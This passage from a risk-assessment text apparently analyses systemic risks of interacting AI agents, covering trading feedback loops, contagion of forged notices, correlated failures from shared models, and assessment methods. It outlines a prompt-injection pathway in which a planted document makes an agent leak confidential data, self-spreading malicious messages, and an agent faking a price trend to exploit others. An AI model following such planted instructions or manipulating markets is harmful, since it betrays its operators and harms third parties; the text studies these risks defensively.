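*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, uses diagrams to show how one event leads to the next, which a list of factors does not show. The diagrams show who exchanges information with whom, and mark each participant as a fixed program, a program with variable output or a human. The study then looks for feedback loops, in which the behaviour of the whole system influences its members. A loop with both reinforcing and dampening influences can settle down, whereas one that only reinforces itself tends to be unstable. Finally, the study puts the events in order and checks whether agents already have the abilities that the scenario requires.

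One of their scenarios concerns agents that trade electricity:

1. A forecast contains mildly good news, such as favourable weather for renewable energy. Several agents classify it as a reason to buy.
2. They place orders automatically, and the price rises slightly.
3. Other agents and human traders, who follow price trends, see the increase and buy too.
4. Trade publications report the rising price. The agents read these reports as further good news, and the cycle begins again.

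Eventually the price of electricity has little to do with the cost of generating it. A power plant failure, or traders taking profits, can then cause a crash. To take part, agents need to turn news into trading signals, place orders without human approval and learn from earlier bids. The Fraunhofer researchers cite examples of all three abilities in financial or energy trading, and evidence that energy market participants followed one another during oil price swings and the COVID-19 pandemic.

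The study gives no probability for this scenario, but a simple model shows what an assessor would have to measure. Suppose that every 1% increase in price causes enough buying to raise the price by another *g*%. The total increase from an initial 1% is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

The price rises by 2% in total if *g* is 0.5, by 5% if it is 0.8, and by 20% if it is 0.95. If *g* is 1 or more, the model has no limit, and the price climbs until something outside the loop stops it. An assessor could estimate *g* by showing a sample of trading agents the same small price increase and adding up their orders. Agents that sell when the price rises too far above costs would reduce *g*. An agent could exploit a high *g* by making a few purchases to fake a trend, then selling to those who follow.

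Other harms in the study develop slowly. In a scenario about welfare benefits, one authority's agent wrongly marks an applicant as high-risk, and other authorities' agents copy the label. Because the agents agree, the label looks reliable, and officials investigate people like the applicant more often. They find more infractions simply because they investigate more. Citizens lose trust and stop applying for help, and the agents treat fewer applications as a sign of falling need. The scenario is based partly on SyRI, a welfare fraud detection system that Dutch authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods.

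Long scenarios can seem more probable than they are, because each step sounds reasonable. If a scenario has six steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 12% chance of happening. The early steps of the welfare scenario, in which agencies copy a wrong label, are much easier to believe than the last one, in which society fragments. An assessor should estimate each step separately and consider the harm if the sequence stops partway.

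### Indicators and contagion

An assessor can also measure properties of a whole population of agents instead of following one scenario. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of this kind from theoretical ecology, adapting models that biologists use to study how populations grow and shrink and how species affect one another.

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, *R*, to measure how an infectious disease spreads through a population, which no test of an individual would reveal. For agents, *R* is the average number of other agents that one compromised agent goes on to compromise.

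In an illustrative example, a forged notice makes an agent forward the same notice to everyone it deals with. Each compromised agent contacts 20 others, and each contact has a 4% chance of succeeding. Then

R = 20 × 0.04 = 0.8

On average, the first agent compromises 0.8 others, those compromise 0.64 more, and so on. One case leads to

1 / (1 − R) = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

compromised agents in total, including the first. This is the same formula as for the price increases, because both processes feed on their own results.

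Now suppose a new model version raises the chance of success from 4% to 6%. *R* becomes 1.2, and the outcome is different in kind. Many outbreaks still die out early by luck. If the number of new cases from each agent follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events), the probability *q* that an outbreak dies out satisfies

q = e^(−R(1 − q))

For R = 1.2 the solution is about 0.69, so about 31% of first cases start a large outbreak. In the model these outbreaks grow without limit, but in reality they grow until the notice mostly reaches agents it has already compromised. In a population of 10,000 agents that contact one another at random, a large outbreak would reach about 3,100. If the notice enters the market at ten separate places, the chance of a large outbreak is about 98%.

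The change from 4% to 6% would raise the number of victims across the market from a handful to thousands, but it would look minor to the pump company, whose agent would still reject 94 of every 100 forged notices.

It also takes a lot of testing to tell whether the market's *R* is above or below 1. If an assessor sends 500 forged notices to test agents and 20 succeed, the estimated success rate is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6% to 6.1%. That puts *R* between 0.5 and 1.2. With 5,000 notices and 200 successes, *R* would be between about 0.7 and 0.9.

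An average can still be misleading. Suppose nine in ten agents have 10 contacts each and the rest, such as those run by large distributors, have 110. The average is still 20. But if the agents that send the most messages also receive the most, more than half of all notices go to the busy ones. A newly compromised agent then has 65 contacts on average, and even at 4%, *R* is 2.6. The assessor therefore has to find the busiest agents first. They are also the best place to intervene, since a filter at a few distributors would limit the spread more than the same filter at hundreds of small buyers.

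Laboratory work suggests that this kind of spread is technically possible. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation with up to a million agents in which a single manipulated image spread through routine exchanges and compromised the whole network. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size, as it would if the number of compromised agents doubled at every step and passed a million after 20 steps. In another experiment, malicious text copied itself from agent to agent. The calculation requires the success rate among agents that companies have configured separately and protected with their own filters, and neither result provides it.

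### The example of bank supervision

Bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors concentrated on whether each bank was sound by itself. Many banks had invested in the same kinds of American mortgages, so they lost money at the same time. Some had also lent to institutions that then failed. Banks that sold assets to protect themselves pushed down the value of what other banks still held. Regulators have since added "macroprudential" rules for the financial system as a whole. Under these rules, they test how all large banks would cope with the same shock and require extra capital from those whose failure would do the most damage.

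Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply this approach to AI agents. Both are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, writing in their own names, and they call the paper preliminary. They begin with the formula banks use for the expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default, the share of the loan the bank would lose and the amount outstanding. For an agent, they replace these with

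expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

where the blast radius is how much the action can reach. Suppose the purchasing agent has a 1% chance each year of paying a forged invoice, can reach €20,000 and would lose half of it for good. The expected harm is 0.01 × 0.5 × €20,000 = €100 a year.

This figure has the weakness that Kaplan and Garrick saw in multiplying probability by consequence, and the weakness gets worse when there are many companies. If 1,000 companies use the same agent and each has a 1% chance a year of losing €10,000, the expected total loss is €100,000 a year whether they fail separately or together. One can see the difference by calculating the average loss in the worst 1% of years, which bankers call the expected shortfall.

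| Number of companies | Expected shortfall per company, if failures are independent | Expected shortfall per company, if one flaw hits all of them at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About €190 | €10,000 |
| 100,000 | About €108 | €10,000 |

When failures are independent, bad years get closer to the average as the group grows, which is why insurance works. But if the flaw is in a model the companies share, adding more companies only makes the total larger. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result, in which the shared model sets a minimum level of risk that adding agents cannot reduce. Real cases would fall between the two columns, since companies that share a model still have different limits and clerks.

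Contagion, the spread of an attack from one agent to others, can be treated as a separate problem. Dividing the agents into groups that can't reach each other, or making them different enough that one attack doesn't work on all of them, can change how far an attack spreads. But separating agents technically may fail if a compromised agent can persuade others through ordinary messages. Agents that defer to one another add to the danger, especially if they defer more under stress.

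Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance. They prove that detection can't substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible, but the proof applies only where a review cannot intercept the irreversible action. The pump company's clerk approves large payments before the money leaves, which would presumably count as prevention. A check the next morning would count as detection and might come too late.

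Companies left to themselves may do too little to secure their agents. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each company pays the full cost of securing its agent, but part of the benefit goes to other companies that the agent would have infected. An AI model shared by many companies is also a more attractive target, because an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them. Both are reasons for a regulator to step in, as regulators do with banks.

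The comparison with banking has limits. A bank supervisor has a list of licensed banks and regularly receives accounts of what each one owns and owes. Agents have no balance sheets, so to run the equivalent of a bank stress test, a supervisor would need to know which companies run agents, which model versions they use, what permissions the agents have and whom they interact with. As noted earlier, Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list the dependencies of even one AI product.

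Nagaraj and Lee also see no equivalent of bank capital for agents, because money set aside can absorb a bank's losses but can't undo a leak of medical records. They propose deciding how tightly to contain each agent instead of calculating how much capital to hold. Agents also change faster than most loan portfolios, since a developer can update the model behind thousands of them overnight. Above all, the numbers in the paper are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee call fitting them to real data the central open problem.

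Limiting dependence on one model also has drawbacks. A company that gives up the best model for diversity may have more failures of its own, and, as the research on shared errors showed, another developer's model may have many of the same flaws. Hammond and colleagues also suggest introducing model updates gradually. If a developer gave a new version to 5% of customers first, a flaw in it would initially reach only those customers. A gradual release seems easier to arrange than a rule about market shares.

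### Abilities spread across many agents

An ecosystem of agents can cause accidents and give attackers a route in, and it might also be able to do things that none of its agents can do alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) holds that capability may arise across many agents. Hammond and colleagues include the same possibility under emergent agency.

An illustrative calculation shows why testing each model might miss this. Suppose a dangerous project has five steps, and five companies each run an agent that specialises in one of them. Each agent succeeds at its own step 90% of the time and at any other step 20% of the time. An agent working alone completes the project with probability

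0.9 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.14%

and if each agent does its own step, the group completes it with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

Five separate assessments would each report a success rate of about one in 700, and all five could be correct.

The calculation optimistically assumes that the agents lose nothing when they pass on their work. Hammond and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles. The share of factual questions about the articles that a model could still answer from the rewritten text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If each of the four handovers in the example succeeded only 90% of the time, the group's success rate would fall to 39%. That is still far above 0.14%, so with imperfect communication the argument is weaker but still holds.

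A more serious objection is that agents of different companies have no obvious reason to join such a project. Somebody would have to divide up the work and pay for it, perhaps a criminal who hires each agent for a task that looks innocent. The assessor can then treat the criminal's plan as a misuse scenario and ask whether any participant could recognise it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did organise themselves, but they belonged to one developer, ran mostly on one model and had similar tasks. The attack is evidence that ability can grow within a group, but much weaker evidence that it will grow among agents of competing companies.

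A developer can test its model in combination with other developers' models, including specialised ones that are better at some steps of a task. But it can't test every combination, and someone may release another model that works well with its own a week after the tests.

### Is the evidence good enough to act on?

It is largely true that ecosystem assessments are speculative, that nobody has checked their predictions and that no one would own the results. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare, and they called for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments. The Fraunhofer study covers systems that mostly don't exist yet and leaves the prevention of their risks to later work. In the EU, as described earlier, the law may not require anyone to look for harm that many modest agents cause together.

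The mechanisms are less speculative. Price-setting programs raised petrol prices in Germany, and in the "flash crash" of 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour while automated traders reacted to one another. More capable programs are unlikely to be immune to the same feedback loops. These cases show that such harm can happen, but not how often it will happen among purchasing agents, so an assessor would have no basis for giving a precise probability of a buying panic.

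The agents in the 2026 Hugging Face and RubyGems incidents all came from OpenAI, so an assessor can learn little from them about what happens when agents of many companies bargain, compete and copy one another in ordinary business.

A regulator can act without a precise forecast. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* draws on public health and climate policy, where governments also have to act under deep uncertainty. It proposes early intervention that can be scaled up, institutions that can adapt, and risk thresholds that trigger a regulatory response. For the market in seals, a threshold might be a certain share of orders coming from agents on one model, or an estimated *R* above 0.8. Setting the threshold would still take judgement, but the regulator could set it before a crisis and revise it as data came in.

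Several organisations already have some of the data:

- Model developers can see whether many customers' agents begin to fail in the same way after an update. They could publish totals without revealing any customer's business, but each developer sees only its own models.
- Banks and payment services can see a sudden increase in changed account details or recalled payments across many companies. They often can't tell whether an agent or a person gave the instruction, unless companies label their agents' payments.
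- Marketplaces and exchanges can see who reacts to whom, and how quickly. With labels for agents' orders, they could estimate *g* from real trading.
- Government testing bodies such as AISI could run agents from several companies in one simulated market, under an agreement that keeps the configurations secret from competitors.

Nobody can calculate *R* from any one of these sources. A developer might measure how often a forged notice succeeds, but only the marketplaces and the companies know how many contacts each agent has. Someone with legal authority, or the trust of the whole industry, would have to combine the figures. Hammond and colleagues suggest starting with basic data, including how often agents deal with other agents rather than people, and which agents have the most connections.

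The pump company could help at little cost by labelling its agents' messages and telling its bank and suppliers about forged notices. It can also protect itself without knowing what the rest of the market will do. For example, it could require its purchasing agent to confirm any shortage a supplier announces with a second source before ordering more than a month's supply. If many buyers adopted the same rule, they would also lower *g* for everyone, as long as the second source was not just repeating the first.

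## Choosing the unit and combining the results

The right unit to assess depends on who is deciding and what they can change. The pump company can guard against a false rumour of a seal shortage without studying the whole seal market, but a regulator worried about the same rumour has to study that market, because the damage depends on how many buyers react.

Published standards offer little guidance on where to set the boundary of an assessment. Ziosi and colleagues classify this gap as a challenge to established risk management rather than a failure to apply it, and they want regulators, developers, supply-chain experts and standards bodies to work on it. Meanwhile, assessors still have to choose a boundary. The six steps below combine the methods described so far. They are not an official standard, and nobody has tested them as a whole.

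### Six steps

1. Name the decision, the person or body that will take it, and the level of risk they would accept.
2. List the ways harm could happen, including those whose causes lie with other organisations.
3. For each scenario, draw the smallest boundary that contains the causes the decision-maker can change.
4. Write down every other cause that matters as a boundary assumption, with a best estimate and a range.
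5. Vary each assumption across its range. If the decision would change, widen the boundary and examine that cause.
6. For each remaining assumption, name who will check it and what would trigger a new assessment. Then list whatever nobody has modelled.

The accepted level of risk in step 1 has to include a unit. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion *per flight hour*. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 *per plant-year* is unacceptable. For agents, a developer with 1,000 customers should expect about one incident a year if each customer just meets a limit of one incident per 1,000 years of operation, even though that limit may sound strict to a single company.

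Starting with the smallest boundary in step 3 keeps the assessment manageable and gives the findings to someone who can act on them, but it is easy to abuse. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) warns that the writers of a safety case may choose a convenient context, narrower than the one in which the AI will run, and so overlook the risks outside it. Steps 4 and 5 make this harder because the assessor still has to list any cause outside the boundary as an assumption and show that the decision would still hold if the assumption were wrong.

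The ranges in step 4 will often be guesses. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that team members make their estimates separately, compare their reasons where the estimates differ widely, and then use the highest estimate that still seems justified. This makes it less likely that one confident member sets the figure for the whole team.

For step 5, it helps to calculate the value at which the decision would change. In an earlier example, the purchasing agent paid a large fraudulent invoice once in 10,000 orders if the clerk read every request, and once in 100 if the clerk approved without reading. Suppose the company will accept at most 5 in 10,000. The share of requests that the clerk can leave unread is then

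m = (0.0005 − 0.0001) / (0.01 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.04

The company can simply assume that the clerk reads the requests only if it is confident that the clerk reads at least 96% of them. If a test with planted requests shows that the clerk misses one in ten, the company has to include the clerk in the system it assesses.

Some assumptions fail together. On a day when the stock agent sends ten times as many requests as usual, the clerk will probably read fewer of them. The assessor should therefore vary assumptions together when the same cause could make them fail.

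Widening the boundary of an assessment doesn't give the decision-maker control over everything inside it. The pump company can ask its payment provider how it checks new bank details, but it can't rewrite the provider's software. If the provider won't answer, the company can assume the details aren't checked and add its own check, forbid the agent to pay new accounts, or not deploy the agent.

Step 6 needs to specify names and dates, because if everyone is responsible for monitoring an assumption, probably no one will do it. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest setting triggers for reassessment, such as a major model update, the discovery of a new exploit or a scheduled review, and making one named person responsible for starting it.

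### Three decisions

The table applies the steps to one scenario for each of three decisions.

| | Releasing a model | Deploying the purchasing agent | Supervising the market for seals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The model developer | The pump company's finance manager | A regulator with authority over the market |
| Scenario | A faulty update harms many customers at once | A forged invoice diverts €20,000 | Buyers' agents all order seals on a false rumour |
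| Causes the decider can change | Tests, the pace of the rollout, the means to reverse it | Prompt, payment rules, the clerk's workload | Reporting duties, labels for agents' orders, limits on rapid ordering |
| Main assumption | Customers can stop their own agents quickly | The model stays the same | Companies' spending limits work as they claim |
| How to vary it | Suppose half the customers need a week | Run the tests on the developer's next version | Suppose agents can get round one limit in five |
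| Who checks it | The developer's customer support team | An engineer who reads the version number in the logs | Inspectors who visit a sample of companies |
| What triggers a new assessment | A new kind of customer, such as hospitals | A new model version, tool or limit | A large shift of orders to agents on one model |
| What stays unmodelled | Copies of the model that the developer cannot update | A fraudster with help from a supplier's staff | Agents of buyers outside the regulator's reach |

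A single decision can need several boundaries. If the developer wants to know whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, the boundary contains the weights, the classifiers and the security that protects the weights from theft. The harness a thief would use with stolen weights starts outside the boundary, but step 5 brings it inside because the result depends heavily on it. For the risk from a faulty update, the boundary contains the rollout process and every deployment that would receive the update. Rough figures for those deployments, such as how many can make payments, are enough.

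The pump company should assess the agent system for the risk of forged invoices, and all three agents for the risk of excess orders. For the risk of biological weapons, it can rely on the developer's tests under the conditions described earlier.

A company can make an assumption matter less. In the rumour example, once the purchasing agent has to confirm shortages with a second source, the company relies much less on any one supplier's honesty and can leave the suppliers outside the assessment boundary.

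The regulator can't watch every clerk at the thousands of companies it sets rules for. Suppose its simulation predicts that a rumour raises prices by 3% if all the companies' spending limits work and by 30% if a fifth of them fail. The prediction then depends mostly on how many limits the regulator assumes will work, so it should inspect real limits at a sample of companies before relying on the simulation. In the EU, as described earlier, it is unclear which authority would have to carry out these inspections.

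### Safeguards at each level

The steps identify causes that somebody can change, but there may be several places to change them. Ziosi and colleagues start from a safety engineering ranking that puts inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and instructions to users last. Design comes first because built-in protection tends to keep working, whereas guards can fail and people can ignore instructions. They apply this ranking to AI by starting with the training data and moving outwards to the model, the system and the ecosystem.

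A developer can remove dangerous material from the data before training. Ziosi and colleagues cite emerging evidence that this can keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects but works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

Model-level measures change behaviour after the model has learned from the data. They include fine-tuning on human feedback and "unlearning", which is meant to remove a harmful ability. Unlearning suppresses the ability in most situations, but attackers can bring it back with prompts or further training. Models also resist attacks poorly. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

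System-level measures include monitoring, filters and techniques that steer the model while it runs. Monitoring has the weaknesses described earlier, such as late responses and alerts tuned to an old model. Filters can let harmful actions through or block legitimate ones.

At the ecosystem level, Ziosi and colleagues mainly discuss information that helps other organisations protect themselves, such as model documentation and incident reports. Developers often leave the limitations and evaluation sections of model documentation blank, though a customer would need them to check its boundary assumptions. Only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response or correction. This information would not stop a buying panic by itself, because someone would still have to slow the orders or stagger the model updates.

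The ranking suits biological weapons better than forged invoices. A genuine change of bank details can look exactly like a forged one, so no training data will teach a model to tell them apart reliably. A fixed rule in the payment service is more dependable than a better-trained model, even though the rule is further from the data. The pump company could also remove the agent's ability to add new payees, which would be inherently safe design at the system level. An assessor should therefore prefer built-in protection to added protection at whichever level the cause lies, and not assume that the model is always the best place to start.

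### A thousand deployments

Suppose a model has 1,000 deployments, and the companies running them have each correctly estimated the yearly probability of a harmful incident. The numbers are illustrative.

| Deployments | Yearly probability for each | Expected incidents a year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 17% |
| 95 | 0.002 | 0.19 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 47% |
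| 1,000 | 0.00053 on average | 0.53 | 100% |

The developer should expect about one incident every two years, and five deployments account for nearly half the risk. These five might be agents with large spending limits and no human approval. An assessor who examined 20 deployments at random would have about a 90% chance of missing all five.

Now add a 1% chance each year of a faulty model update that harms 300 deployments at once. This adds

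0.01 × 300 = 3.0

expected incidents a year, for a total of 3.53. About 85% of the total now comes from one rare event, which the separate assessments omitted because each company took the model as given.

Past incidents would give little warning of a faulty update. If the other incidents are independent, adding the risk of a faulty update lowers the chance of a year without any incident from about 58.5% to 57.9%. A developer that faces this risk still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a faulty update.

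If every company included the update in its own assessment, the total would be correct, but it wouldn't show that many deployments could fail together. If all deployments are equally exposed, each has an additional yearly probability of 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3%, which across 1,000 deployments again adds up to 3.0. Someone who treated those probabilities as independent would expect about three additional incidents every year, but there would be none in most years and 300 in a bad one. The combined result therefore has to include both the expected total and the largest number of deployments that could fail together.

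The wider view also changes which repair looks best. Preventing every separate incident at the five riskiest deployments would reduce the total from 3.53 to 3.28. If the developer instead released each update to 5% of customers first, and always caught the flaw at that stage, a faulty update would harm about 15 deployments rather than 300, and the total would fall to 0.68. The five companies should still repair their own agents, since they can't change how the developer releases updates.

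### From a system's properties to harm in society

The calculation started with known probabilities, but an assessor more often has to work out how a property of an AI system could cause harm far from the system. Wisakanto and colleagues address this case by adapting probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use in nuclear power and aerospace to estimate the likelihood and severity of accidents from the sequences of events that could cause them.

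The assessor begins with the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances, such as access to tools. Each could be the start of a pathway that ends in harm to individuals, society or the natural world. One of their examples concerns an agent that adds outside documents to its own store of information:

1. An attacker writes a document that contains misleading data or hidden instructions.
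2. The agent processes the document and stores it.
3. During later, routine work, the agent retrieves the document and follows the instructions.
4. It sends confidential data to someone who should not have it.

The assessor can work forwards from the agent's ability to take in documents, or backwards from the leaked data. Doing both helps find steps that one direction would miss.

The assessor then estimates each step, given that the previous ones have happened. In a simplified form,

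P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Test results can support individual steps. If testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence for one factor, but the assessor still has to judge how closely the test resembles real attacks. Exact probabilities would often imply more precision than the evidence supports, so Wisakanto and colleagues use nine broad bands for likelihood and six for severity. A table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9.

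The method gets from one system to society by using "propagation operators", which describe ways that harm can spread or grow. "Accumulation", for example, means that small harms add up over time. "Correlation" covers harm that can emerge when many users or copies make related decisions, and that tests of a single system don't reveal. In the example of 1,000 deployments, considering correlation should lead the assessor to include a scenario in which 300 deployments fail at once, as well as the one in which a single deployment fails.

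This connects the levels by making the assessor follow a harm past the point where the developer's control ends, but the connection is mostly conceptual. An assessor can use the correlation operator as a reminder to ask how many deployments would fail together, but it doesn't supply the number 300. Wisakanto and colleagues expect most estimates of societal steps to rely on structured expert judgement. They also say that the field still needs methods for modelling correlated failures across several AI systems, and that current approaches often focus on a single system.

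The severity scale fits large harms better than small ones. One example at its lowest level is a scam that steals about $20 million, roughly a thousand times what the pump company could lose to one forged invoice. The company could use the method but would need its own scale. The spreadsheet for applying the method was still an early test version when Wisakanto and colleagues described it, and they had not yet published full case studies.

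### How combining results goes wrong

A developer and a deployer can each rely on the other for the same protection. Suppose that a model accepts one forged invoice in ten, and that a check of new bank details would stop 99% of those. The developer reports that only one forgery in 1,000 leads to a loss, on the assumption that customers make this check. The pump company sees the figure, concludes that the model is good at spotting forgeries, and leaves the check out. It then loses money on one forgery in ten, a hundred times the reported rate. To prevent this, when one organisation makes an assumption about the other, someone at the other should confirm it in writing. The assessor should treat an unconfirmed assumption as false.

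Adding up reports can count the same risk twice. If the developer of the model with 1,000 deployments includes 3.0 expected incidents from faulty updates, and every customer also includes its own 0.3% share, the total comes to 6.53 instead of 3.53. To avoid this, all the reports could use the same name for each scenario, and one owner could enter it in the total. Counting a safeguard twice understates the risk. If the developer's failure rate already includes a filter that blocks 90% of attacks, a customer who reduces the rate by another 90% for the same filter gets a tenth of the correct figure.

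An average can meet a risk limit even when some deployments far exceed it. In the example, the average yearly probability is 0.00053, which is below a limit of 0.001 per deployment, but 95 deployments are at twice the limit and five are at 50 times the limit. Wisakanto and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the highest risk level among the scenarios for each part of the assessment, so that milder scenarios don't dilute it. But a maximum doesn't show how many deployments have that level of risk. It would stay the same if 500 deployments, rather than five, had a yearly probability of 0.05, although the expected number of incidents from them would rise from 0.25 to 25 a year. A useful summary therefore includes the worst individual risk, the number of deployments that exceed the limit, the expected total, and the largest simultaneous failure.

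Readers can easily mistake a missing level for zero risk. If nobody has assessed updates, the report should give the expected total as 0.53 plus an unknown amount. Even a rough range is more useful than leaving the level out. If the yearly chance of a faulty update is between 0.1% and 5%, updates add between 0.3 and 15 expected incidents a year. This range is too wide to support a confident decision, but it shows that learning more about updates would be worth more than another test of a low-risk deployment.

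Risk can also grow unnoticed when the baseline keeps changing. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often assess "marginal risk", the change from a baseline such as human performance, their own previous model or competitors' models. Suppose a developer accepts any new version that is at most 10% riskier than the last. After ten versions, the risk could be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original, even though every version passed. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous version would reveal the increase.

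A correct list of risks doesn't show whether the total risk is acceptable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers' frameworks tend to judge risks one at a time and often leave unclear how to combine them. A weighted sum is one possible method, but someone must decide how much stolen money equals one privacy violation. Another principle, "globally at least equivalent", accepts a risk if an equal or greater reduction elsewhere offsets it. This can be reasonable when the same people bear both risks, but it would be hard to defend if the pump company lost less money to fraud because it left honest suppliers unpaid for months. It seems safer to reject any plan with a risk that is unacceptable by itself, and to allow trade-offs only among the other risks.

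### Is it worth assessing every level?

The main reason to assess every level is that each assessment examines causes that the others take as given. But Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs substantial resources, which can rule it out for urgent decisions or small organisations. They provide several depths of assessment, from a broad scan to a detailed analysis of how risks interact and spread. They choose breadth over depth when they can't have both, because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

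The same approach can reduce the time needed to assess the 1,000 deployments. If a full assessment takes 20 working days, assessing all of them takes 20,000 days. Suppose a half-day screening can identify the 100 riskiest. Screening all 1,000 and fully assessing those 100 takes 500 + 2,000 = 2,500 days, and covers 83% of the expected incidents from separate causes. Covering faulty updates takes only one additional assessment, by the developer.

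The saving depends on good screening. If screening wrongly puts one of the five riskiest deployments among the 900 safest, that deployment adds 0.05 expected incidents to a group that seemed to have only 0.09. Random checks probably won't find the mistake, since a sample of 30 from that group would include the misplaced deployment only about 3% of the time. The screening should therefore use facts that are hard to get wrong, such as whether the agent can make payments and how large they can be.

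Having more assessors can also weaken responsibility. If the developer, the vendor, the pump company and a regulator all check for forged invoices, each may expect one of the others to find the problem. Overlapping checks are still useful when the assessors work independently, because one may notice what another missed, but there is a risk that nobody is responsible for acting on what they find.

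It helps to separate owning a risk from checking it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The people who hold them must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. On a small scale, the pump company could have the finance manager own the risk of fraud, an engineer monitor the agent, an auditor from outside the department check their work, and the managing director oversee all three.

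The Code allocates these responsibilities within a single provider. A contract has to allocate similar responsibilities between a developer and its customers, for example by requiring the developer to announce a new model version 30 days in advance and the customer to retest its agent before switching. No contract connects all the buyers of seals. If no regulator or industry body has agreed to own the risk of a buying panic, the assessor should write "no owner" beside that scenario instead of assigning the risk to a company that cannot prevent it.
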